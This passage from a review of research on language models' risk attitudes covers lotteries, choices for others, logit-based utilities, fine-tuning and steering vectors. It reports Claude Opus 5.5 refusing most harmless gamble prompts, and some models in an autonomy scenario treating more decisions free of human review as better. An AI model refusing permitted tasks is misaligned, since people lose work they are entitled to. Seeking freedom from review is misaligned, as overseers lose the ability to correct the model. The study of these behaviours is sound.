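But wealth can't explain the caution at $10. The same person would give up only about a hundredth of a cent to avoid that lottery, while Opus 5 gives up about 50 cents. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rabin's demonstration that, under expected utility, even modest caution over small stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. For example, an exponential utility function curved enough to produce a 5% premium at $10 produces a premium of 33% at $100 and 48% at $1,000. Opus 5 is far less cautious than that,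 even at $10 million.

### Two readings of a 15% premium

Logarithmic utility gives a premium of 13.4% on these lotteries, because the certainty equivalent is √(0.5 × 1.5), or about 0.866, times the expected value. Fitting the choices of Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at $10 million therefore requires slightly more curvature than logarithmic utility has. In the power form, σ would be about −0.12, and x^σ would have a minus sign in front so that utility still rises with money.

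The same premium also fits linear utility with a weight of 0.35 on the better prize, because 0.35 × $15 million + 0.65 × $5 million = $8.5 million.

Neither set of values fits at $10, where the premium is 5%. Under the utility reading, σ must be about 0.63, and under the weighting reading, w(0.5) must be 0.45. A different utility function can fit the change in the premium, because utility depends on the amount of money. But if utility is linear, the weight of an even chance has to fall from 0.45 to 0.35 as the stakes rise, and in prospect theory the weighting function doesn't change with the stakes.

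Some evidence suggests that people's weights change in this way. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, asked 153 students in Beijing to price lotteries for real money, with prizes up to about a month's income. The students became more risk averse over gains as the stakes rose. The fitted value function hardly changed, but the fitted weights of the larger prizes fell. The change came entirely from the 73% of students who distorted probabilities. The rest roughly followed expected value at all stakes.

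Fehr-Duda and colleagues had assumed power utility, which can't produce a rising percentage, so the change had to appear in the weights. Bouchouicha and Vieider found the same shift in weights in their own data, then replaced the power function with a logarithmic one that is almost straight for small payoffs. The shift disappeared in their experiment with real money, but some of it remained in a second experiment with larger, hypothetical payoffs. Khaw, Li and Woodford, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, attribute all departures from risk neutrality to people adapting to noise in their own thinking, without assuming curved utility or distorted weights.

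Bouchouicha and Vieider's function would also bring the models' results closer to prospect theory. With a fixed weight of 0.40, it predicts a premium of 10% at very low stakes and up to 22% at very high ones, close to Sonnet 5's 10% and 24%. With a weight of 0.45, it predicts premiums from 5% to 18%, a range that includes the figures for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those models may therefore have curved utility and a stable weight below one half, but the stakes experiment can't confirm this because all its lotteries have the same ratio between the two prizes.

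Even a reliable weight of 0.35 for a 50% chance would not show how a model weights small chances. The Tversky–Kahneman formula with γ of about 0.5 and the simpler function p^γ with γ of about 1.5 both produce that weight, but the first gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.20 and the second gives it 0.03. An agent using the first would overpay for lottery tickets, while an agent using the second would ignore them. Mikaelson and colleagues list their use of only even odds as a limitation, and note that very small chances of extreme outcomes matter most for safety.

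### Narrow and wide gambles

A second set of bare money gambles varied the gap between the two payoffs as well as the stakes, which helps separate utility from weighting. Mikaelson and colleagues describe each certainty equivalent by its position on a scale from the worse payoff, 0, to the better one, 1. A risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent is at 0.5. With linear utility, the certainty equivalent is at w(0.5) for every gamble, because the weight determines how far it lies from the worse payoff toward the better one. With curved utility, it is close to 0.5 when the payoffs are close together, since any smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, and lower when they are far apart.

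| | $3.40 or $4.60 | $0 or $8 | $170 or $230 | $0 or $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: σ = 0.5, no weighting | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Prediction: linear utility, w(0.5) = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
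| Kimi K3 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are risk neutral here, except that they choose the sure amount when it equals the gamble's expected value.

Kimi K3's results look much more like a weight than like curved utility. A weight of about 0.4 fits both its value of about $3.22 for the gamble between $0 and $8 and its position of 0.39 for the gamble between $3.40 and $4.60. Curved utility with a σ of 0.76 would also explain the first result, but it would put the position for the second gamble at 0.49.

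GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern at low stakes, but its position in the narrow gamble falls by 0.14 as the stakes rise. Changing from linear to logarithmic utility would lower it by less than 0.04. The explanation must therefore include either a weight that depends on the stakes or some other rule, such as accepting a sure amount more readily when the sums are large. The aversion to complexity discussed earlier, which cannot be distinguished from a weight when the odds are even, could also explain the fall, but it too would have to grow with the stakes.

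These gambles also cast doubt on the stakes experiment as a guide to individual models, because a model can apparently be sensitive to stakes in one set of prompts and not in another. Llama 4 Maverick barely reacted to stakes in that experiment, but here its premium was about 15% for the gamble between $0 and $8 and 38% for the one between $0 and $400. Gemini 3.8 Flash was cautious in the stakes experiment even at $10, but was neutral for bare gambles with expected values from $4 to $200. Qwen3-8B looked neutral in the stakes experiment, but when the worse payoff was zero, it took every sure amount, however small.

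### Tokens for the model, a person or another AI

To vary who benefits, Mikaelson and colleagues returned to the 50% chance of 20 tokens. The model chose for itself, for a person whose preferences it had to estimate, or for another AI system whose preferences it had to estimate. The table shows the certainty equivalents in tokens, where about 9.5 means that the model is risk neutral and takes the sure amount in a tie:

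| Model | Itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

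The first five models distinguish between recipients, and all five are most cautious for a person. Llama 4 Maverick could be risk neutral for everyone and differ only in how it breaks ties, gambling for itself and taking the sure amount for a person. Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shift by more than one token, which ties alone can't explain.

The payoffs and the chance are the same in every column, so no single utility function over tokens can produce these differences. The simplest explanation is that the model estimated the person's preferences, as the prompt asked, though a separate, more curved utility function for the person's tokens could also account for them. The human median parameters predict a price of about 7.5 tokens, close to what Opus 5 and Kimi K3 chose. If the simplest explanation is right, their caution reflects a belief about people and is little evidence of how the models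 themselves value money or chance.

A learned rule such as "take fewer risks with other people's property" would have the same effect. Mikaelson and colleagues note that people are also often more cautious when choosing for someone else. The rule would have to apply mainly to humans, because Opus 5 is slightly less cautious for another AI than for itself. A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling the model that the person only wants the highest average number of tokens. A model that is estimating the person's preferences should then move to about 9.5, while one that follows a rule of caution should stay near 8.

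Mikaelson and colleagues interpret the other four models' indifference as a sign of strong commitment to maximizing expected value. The indifference might also reflect an assumption that every token is equally useful, since nothing in the prompt suggests that a person would find the second ten tokens less useful than the first ten.

### Giving the tokens a use

In the next step, the prompt explained what the final number of tokens would determine. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant either more processor cores for future tasks or stronger steering of its future responses toward helpful and aligned behavior. For a person, each token was worth $10. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent changed for five of the nine models. A negative number means more caution, and a dash means no statistically reliable change.

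| Model | Own cores | Own steering | Other AI's cores | Other AI's steering | Person's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51 | −1.06 | −0.89 | −1.18 | – |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29 | −0.73 | – | −0.59 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | −0.45 | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | – | – | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – | – |

Across all nine models, 42 comparisons gave usable results. Twenty showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward caution. Most changes were smaller than the one-token step between sure amounts, so they reflect different choice rates at one or two offers.

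Curved utility is a natural explanation for the changes involving cores and steering. Twice as many cores may be less than twice as useful, and the prompt gave no exchange rate, so the model had to guess how much each token was worth. Mikaelson and colleagues did not measure how useful the models considered these goods, and they say their design does not separate a good's declining usefulness from risk attitude.

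Money is easier to interpret because the exchange rate is fixed. Converting tokens to dollars multiplies every payoff by ten, which doesn't change choices under power utility. Gemini 3.8 Flash was neutral for bare dollar gambles of the same size and became clearly cautious only when the dollars belonged to a person, so the dollar unit alone doesn't explain its caution.

The researchers add the two changes for Gemini, 0.39 tokens for choosing on a person's behalf and 0.67 for attaching money, and get the total of 1.06. They take this and similar sums as a sign that the effects don't interact. But the first change is measured from the model's own tokens to a person's tokens, and the second from there to a person's money, so the two must add up to the total whether or not the effects interact. Testing for an interaction would require a version in which the model itself receives the money.

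### Pension funds and AI autonomy

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic stories, six about human concerns such as medicine and farming and seven about an AI system's own resources or standing. Each offered a choice between a sure result and a 50-50 gamble. To isolate the effect of the story, they used each model's choices between bare gambles to predict its response to a gamble of the same size and spread, then compared its response to the story with that prediction. Nine of the stories made Opus 5 more cautious. Only one, about a teachers' pension fund, made GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro more cautious, and none made Sonnet 5 more cautious.

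In the pension story, one fund pays a guaranteed rate every year for a decade, and the other pays either 12% every year or 2% every year. The risky fund turns each dollar into $3.11 or $1.22, an average of $2.16. A guaranteed 5.5% a year produces only $1.71, yet GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in one of the published answers. If utility is calculated on final wealth, that choice requires a σ below about −1.25. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium at $10 million implies much weaker risk aversion, with a σ of about 0.4.

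The written answers mention duties to retirees and the harm of a funding shortfall, which are sensible reasons for caution that the rate of return leaves out. These reasons may also come from standard investment advice in the training data, as Mikaelson and colleagues suggest. A fixed utility function is an unlikely explanation, because Opus 5 gave two inconsistent answers when offered the same sure 5%. In one, it assumed a σ of about −4 and took the sure return. In the other, it considered a σ of −9, which is far more cautious, but still chose the gamble. It calculated that the risky fund was worth a sure 5.9% a year, which is correct for a single year, but the figure over the full decade is about 2.8%.

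The story with the largest effect on Opus 5 was about autonomy. An AI system could either make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. In one answer, Opus 5 preferred a sure 14 to the gamble, whose expected value is 45. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared expected values, treating more unreviewed decisions as better.

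If Opus 5's explanation is accurate, this is not risk aversion, because an agent that sees no benefit in more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, whatever its attitude to risk. Opus 5 also cited the fact that the bad outcome in the story results from errors in the oversight arrangement as evidence that the riskier arrangement was unreliable.

### Refusals by Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the prompts that the researchers left it out of their analysis. It always refused to choose for itself, even when the tokens had no use, and it refused 69% of the time when it chose for a person and the tokens had no stated use. It refused 70% of the stories about AI and 33% of those about human concerns. For some bare money gambles, the refusal rate reached 33%. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the prompts.

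The paper's introduction describes Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk averse, but refusing to answer is not the same as choosing the safer option. In the autonomy story, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Risk aversion would not depend on the order. The refusals came with a safety filter code that gave no reason, and Mikaelson and colleagues consider them a reaction to the wording. Fitting a curve to the remaining answers would not fix this, because the answered prompts are not a random sample.

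### Hypothetical payoffs

No model in these experiments received any money, tokens or processor cores, and the researchers did not try to convince the models that they would. This matters with people. Fehr-Duda and colleagues report that Holt and Laury's subjects became more risk averse as real stakes rose, but did not change when the payoffs were hypothetical. Bouchouicha and Vieider, however, found that risk aversion did increase as hypothetical payoffs rose.

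This complicates one explanation Mikaelson and colleagues offer for the stakes effect, that models reproduce human behavior from their training data. A model could have learned how people act when the money is real, or how they answer a survey, and the two may differ. They also suggest that safety training teaches models to be more careful when more is at stake. They tested neither explanation.

A related experiment makes it less likely that models are simply imitating people. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in cooperation games by a constant. Higher stakes usually have modest effects on people, in the same direction across studies of a given game. The five models' cooperation changed in different and often opposite directions, and Grok's changed by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the change happened among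 very small payoffs, where a person would notice no meaningful difference. The result shows that a model can react strongly to the size of the numbers when nothing real depends on them. It doesn't settle why Sonnet 5 gives up 24% of a $10 million gamble, because choices in cooperation games also depend on what the other player will do.

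## Evidence from model internals and from training

Researchers mostly have to infer people's preferences from their choices. With a language model whose weights are public, they can also read the numbers it computes before it answers, change those numbers, or train the model further. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models can make the same choice through different internal processes. Evidence from inside the models could therefore help distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices. So far, researchers have measured and shifted how cautiously models answer, but they haven't shown whether the caution comes from how a model uses the stated chances.

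### Logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that when a model must answer with a single token, its logits act as utilities that researchers can read directly. They start from the random-utility model, which economists use to describe noisy choices. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. With two options and shocks of size τ, the agent chooses A when

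u(A) + τε(A) > u(B) + τε(B).

This happens when ε(B) − ε(A) is less than [u(A) − u(B)]/τ. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and therefore

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]/τ)) = exp(u(A)/τ) / [exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ)].

The last expression is also the rule for sampling a token, with logits in place of utilities and the temperature in place of τ. This holds for any number of tokens, but it is exact only if the software samples from every possible token. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that some common settings allow only the most likely ones. Buchanan and Foster turned those settings off.

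This result describes sampling, not preferences, since it applies equally to the logit for "Paris" after "The capital of France is", which nobody would call a utility. Buchanan and Foster therefore assume that the logit of an answer letter equals a constant κ times the value of the option it stands for, plus a term that is the same for every token. The constant κ corresponds to choice sensitivity in the earlier formulas. They then test whether the models' choices are consistent with this assumption.

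### Twelve models choose a portfolio

In each prompt, a model chose between two investment portfolios. For example, one might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary around their average. The model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven open models and estimated choice rates for five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from repeated answers.

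They valued a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation s as

V = μ − b(μ² + s²).

This is the expected utility of an agent whose utility for a return x is x − bx². The coefficient b (β in the paper) therefore measures the curvature of utility and is 0 for a risk-neutral agent. The prompts contain no stated chances, so the estimates can't show how a model weights them.

All 12 models had a positive b, from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. To accept a standard deviation of 40% instead, an agent with Qwen3-8B's b would need an expected return of about 12.3%, and one with Ministral's would need about 22.6%. In the first example, an agent with any b below about 0.017 would choose the portfolio with the 12% return over the safer one, so even an agent with Ministral's b would do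 so.

The estimates depend heavily on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact list, b fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral, and from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the example above, an agent with Llama's values would ask for 18.6% under the original wording but 10.1% under the compact one. This difference within one model is larger than the differences between models under the original wording, so a single b describes the model poorly.

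A model without a utility function over returns would also produce a positive b if it treated a higher return as good and a higher standard deviation as bad, without considering what returns might occur. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps when the researchers selected pairs to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% when they selected pairs at random. The value of b changed by no more than 12%.

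### When position changes the logits

Before estimating b, Buchanan and Foster ran six tests of whether the choices fit a stable utility function. A perfect score in each is 1:

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers only with the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.00 to 0.84 |
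| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and a lower standard deviation is the likelier choice | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios don't run in a circle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse than another to better, the odds pass through even | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

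The last test differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. The high scores for monotonicity, transitivity and continuity show that the models responded sensibly to the two numbers. But a simple rule that rewards return and penalizes standard deviation would pass all three tests, so these scores don't establish that the models maximize expected utility.

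The reflexivity scores are the main problem with interpreting logits as utilities. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.0000, which requires an average logit gap of more than 10 between two copies of the same portfolio. In the main estimates for this model, each extra percentage point of return adds about 1.5 to a portfolio's logit. If the logits were utilities, a portfolio's position in the menu would matter as much as about 7 percentage points of annual return.

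Buchanan and Foster respond that choosing between identical portfolios has no economic consequence, and that position bias affects choices only in that case. Results in their appendix contradict the second claim. When the portfolios swapped places, the seven open models chose the same position in 14% of cases where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the researchers had matched the portfolios to have equal value. They never did so when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The 14% matters most because choices between return and risk are the ones that reveal a risk attitude.

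To correct for position, the researchers compare the logit gap in the two orders. Suppose the logit for A is 3 higher than the logit for B, and 1 lower after the portfolios swap places. The researchers attribute half the difference between the two gaps, which is 2, to the portfolios and the remaining 1 to position. The corrected gap is a reasonable measure of which portfolio a model favors, but it can't show that the logits are utilities, because the calculation gives an answer for any logits. A model in ordinary use also answers from the uncorrected logits.

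Similarly, a model that scores better when a third portfolio is added isn't necessarily more stable. Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the logit gap between the original two portfolios, enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which corresponds to a change of only 0.16, but its logits also respond much less to returns. The change is equivalent to a difference in return of about 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama.

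When four of the open models explained their reasoning before choosing, the position effect grew in all four, while b fell in two and rose in two. The logits after an explanation are also harder to interpret, because they probably reflect the model's written conclusion more than how strongly it favored one portfolio beforehand.

### Training a model to be cautious

Buchanan and Foster next trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude. For each training pair, they calculated the difference in value under a target b and adjusted the model's weights until its logit gap was close to κ times that difference. They also penalized the model for favoring one position and for reacting to a worse third portfolio. On new pairs, the estimated b was 0.000087 for the version with a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for the version with a target of 0.0045. The paper reports that both targets lie within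 the 95% confidence intervals, but both lie just outside the intervals calculated from its standard errors. The match is still very close in practical terms. The reflexivity score also rose from 0.84 to about 0.99.

This result shows that the estimation method can recover a known b when the logits follow the formula, but not that the original model's logits came from a utility function. The new pairs also had the same format as the training pairs, so the retrained models may have learned only a rule for combining two percentages. Offering them a choice between a sure $45 and an even chance of $100 would help show whether the training changed a more general attitude to risk.

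Training for other purposes may also change how cautious a model appears. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained versions of Mistral 7B on conversations that demonstrated harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty, with about 60 examples of each. They then asked each model whether it was risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. The original model mostly answered risk neutral, while the version trained on all three kinds of examples answered risk averse 98% of the time.

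That figure measures how the models describe themselves, not how they choose between lotteries. Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models how much of $10 they would put into an asset equally likely to double the investment or lose it all. The version trained on all three kinds was the most conservative, and training still made models cautious when the prompt told them to be risk loving.

The investment question can't show how strong a model's caution is, or whether it comes from curved utility or from probability weighting. Every amount invested is a fair gamble, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between all amounts. Investing nothing is the best choice under any concave utility function, however slight the curve, and also under linear utility if the weight on winning is below one half.

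Another result suggests the training may have damaged the model's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues had the models predict companies' investment from their earnings calls. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the version trained on all three kinds, and that version's scores alone no longer significantly predicted actual spending. They call this excessive caution, but a model that had stopped distinguishing between companies could produce the same result. They compared the trained versions with the original model, not with one trained on a similar number of unrelated conversations, so some of the change may have come from training on so few examples.

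Results from more recent models give little support for a simple link between alignment training and risk aversion. The full-size OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became less cautious from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. This isn't a direct test of Ouyang and colleagues' finding, because much besides alignment training changed between those models.

### Steering Gemma's choices

Researchers can also change a model's choices without retraining it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs.

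*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* built steering vectors for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from a map of the model's preferences over the probability triangle. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the chances varied. Gemma made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, and after each choice, the gamble it picked was paired with a new, randomly generated one. The order of the options was randomized, and the prompt included no record of earlier choices.

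The method assumes that each gamble has some attractiveness a, and that the model accepts a new gamble over the current one with probability

a(new) / [a(new) + a(current)].

If one gamble is three times as attractive as another, the model chooses it in 75% of direct comparisons. Over a long series of choices, the more attractive gamble is also the current gamble three times as often as the other. The researchers could therefore map Gemma's preferences by recording how often its chosen gambles fell in each part of the triangle.

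Gemma's map showed neither the parallel indifference lines of expected utility nor the fanning curves of cumulative prospect theory, but the researchers compared the maps only by general appearance and didn't fit either theory to the choices. Position bias may also have flattened the map, because a model that chooses by position accepts new gambles about half the time, regardless of their quality, when the order is random. Buchanan and Foster found that position decided 18% of the same Gemma model's choices between return and risk. A second map, based on Gemma's stated willingness to pay for each gamble, looked coarser and quite different from the first.

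To build a steering vector, the researchers asked Gemma to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations. They then fitted a regression to predict the gamble's place on the preference map from these activations, and used the regression coefficients as the vector. They made a second vector in the same way from the payment map, and a third by comparing activations for words such as "danger" and "safety".

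They tested the vectors on an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, and the same two pairs as losses. Adding either of the regression-based vectors made Gemma take more risks, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious. The vector based on words had little effect. The paper graphs the size of these shifts but gives no numbers. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a smaller version, always chose the gamble, and none of the vectors had much effect on this.

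The shifts don't necessarily represent large changes in how Gemma values money. The 5% gambles have the same expected value as the sure amounts, and the 80% gambles differ from them by only $200, so a small change in the logits could reverse these choices. The published example prompt also lists the gamble as option A. If every prompt used that order, a vector that favored the letter "A" would look like a vector for risk seeking. Swapping the options would test this.

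These four pairs can't show whether steering changed Gemma's utility function or how it uses the stated chance. If Gemma becomes more willing to take the 80% chance of $4,000, its utility function may have become less concave, or it may be giving the 80% more weight. The pairs with losses help a little, because giving more weight to every stated chance would make those gambles less attractive. But all four gambles would become more attractive if Gemma gave more weight to the best outcome, had a convex utility function over total wealth, or liked uncertain options in general. Repeating the test with the two-prize lotteries described earlier could separate some of these explanations.

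The steering vectors also changed how Gemma rated the risk of 150 activities, including bungee jumping and betting on horses. These prompts contained no stated chances or payoffs, which suggests that the vectors affect something broader than a utility curve or a rule for using percentages. However, steering affected the ratings most when applied to earlier layers and the choices most when applied to layers near the output. Each layer also had its own vector, so the two effects may have different causes.

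### A model trained only on arithmetic

The same three researchers had earlier studied how human-like attitudes to risk might arise from arithmetic, in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024). They trained a very small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on one million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data included no ordinary language and no human choices.

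In one version, the probabilities and amounts followed patterns found in everyday life. Small amounts were much more common than large ones, and about 60% of the probabilities were below 10% or above 90%. In another version, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. Zhu and colleagues gave the trained model the expected-value calculation for each gamble and recorded its activations. They then fitted a regression that used these activations to predict how often people chose each gamble. The table shows how much of the variation in a large set of human choices each method explained:

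| Source of the predictions | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers but corrupted answers | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, activations | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% |

A regression fitted to human choices turned Arithmetic-GPT's activations into predictions, so the model did not choose like a person on its own. Realistic numbers added only 1.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came simply from training on equations, and much of it remained even when the answers were corrupted.

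Training on realistic numbers had a clearer effect on how the model represented probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's activations for each probability to a single value, these values resembled a weighting curve with a γ of 0.58, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61 for people. The version trained on evenly spread numbers had less human-like curves but predicted human choices almost as well, so the human-like curve can't account for most of the model's success.

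This curve also shows only how far apart the model places different probabilities, not how it weights them when choosing. A model trained mostly on chances near 0% and 100% may learn to distinguish those more finely, while later layers still multiply each probability by its payoff correctly. Arithmetic training doesn't always lead to human-like choices either. In Ge and colleagues' study, the models trained in mathematical reasoning made nearly risk-neutral choices.

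The two rows for Llama 3 show that a model can contain information that predicts human choices without using it to make similar choices itself. Llama's activations could predict most of the variation in human choices, but its own choices matched people's poorly.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that activations in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B at the moment of choice best predicted how aggressively the models bet in a slot-machine game and an investment game. In a third game, the activations best predicted how much the models raised their bets after losing. A signal found in one task may therefore mean something different in another.

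### Changing the chance but not the payoff

To test how a model uses a stated chance, researchers would need to find the activations that represent it and change them without changing how the model represents the payoffs. This would require gambles in which chances and payoffs vary independently. In the Gemma study, the payoffs were always $0, $50 and $100, so a higher chance of $100 also made the gamble more valuable. A vector built from such gambles can't separate the chance from the gamble's value.

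A regression trained on a model's activations may recover the "50%" stated in a prompt even if that number does not affect the model's choices. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers could take the relevant activations from a prompt that states a 70% chance and insert them into an otherwise identical prompt that states 50%. If the model then values the lottery as it normally values a 70% chance, and its choices between sure amounts stay the same, those activations probably represent the chance it uses when choosing.

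To distinguish a misread chance from an attitude to chance, researchers need to ask the model a question that doesn't involve preferences. Suppose two-prize lotteries have shown that a model's utility is linear, but it values a 50% chance of $100 at $36. Researchers could ask how many wins it expects in 100 independent plays, and check whether inserting activations recorded for a 70% chance changes both this answer and the valuation. If the unaltered model answers 36, it has probably misread the chance. If it answers 50, it has probably read the chance correctly but given it less weight in the choice. If the inserted activations change the expected number of wins but not the valuation, the model isn't using that representation of the chance to value the lottery.
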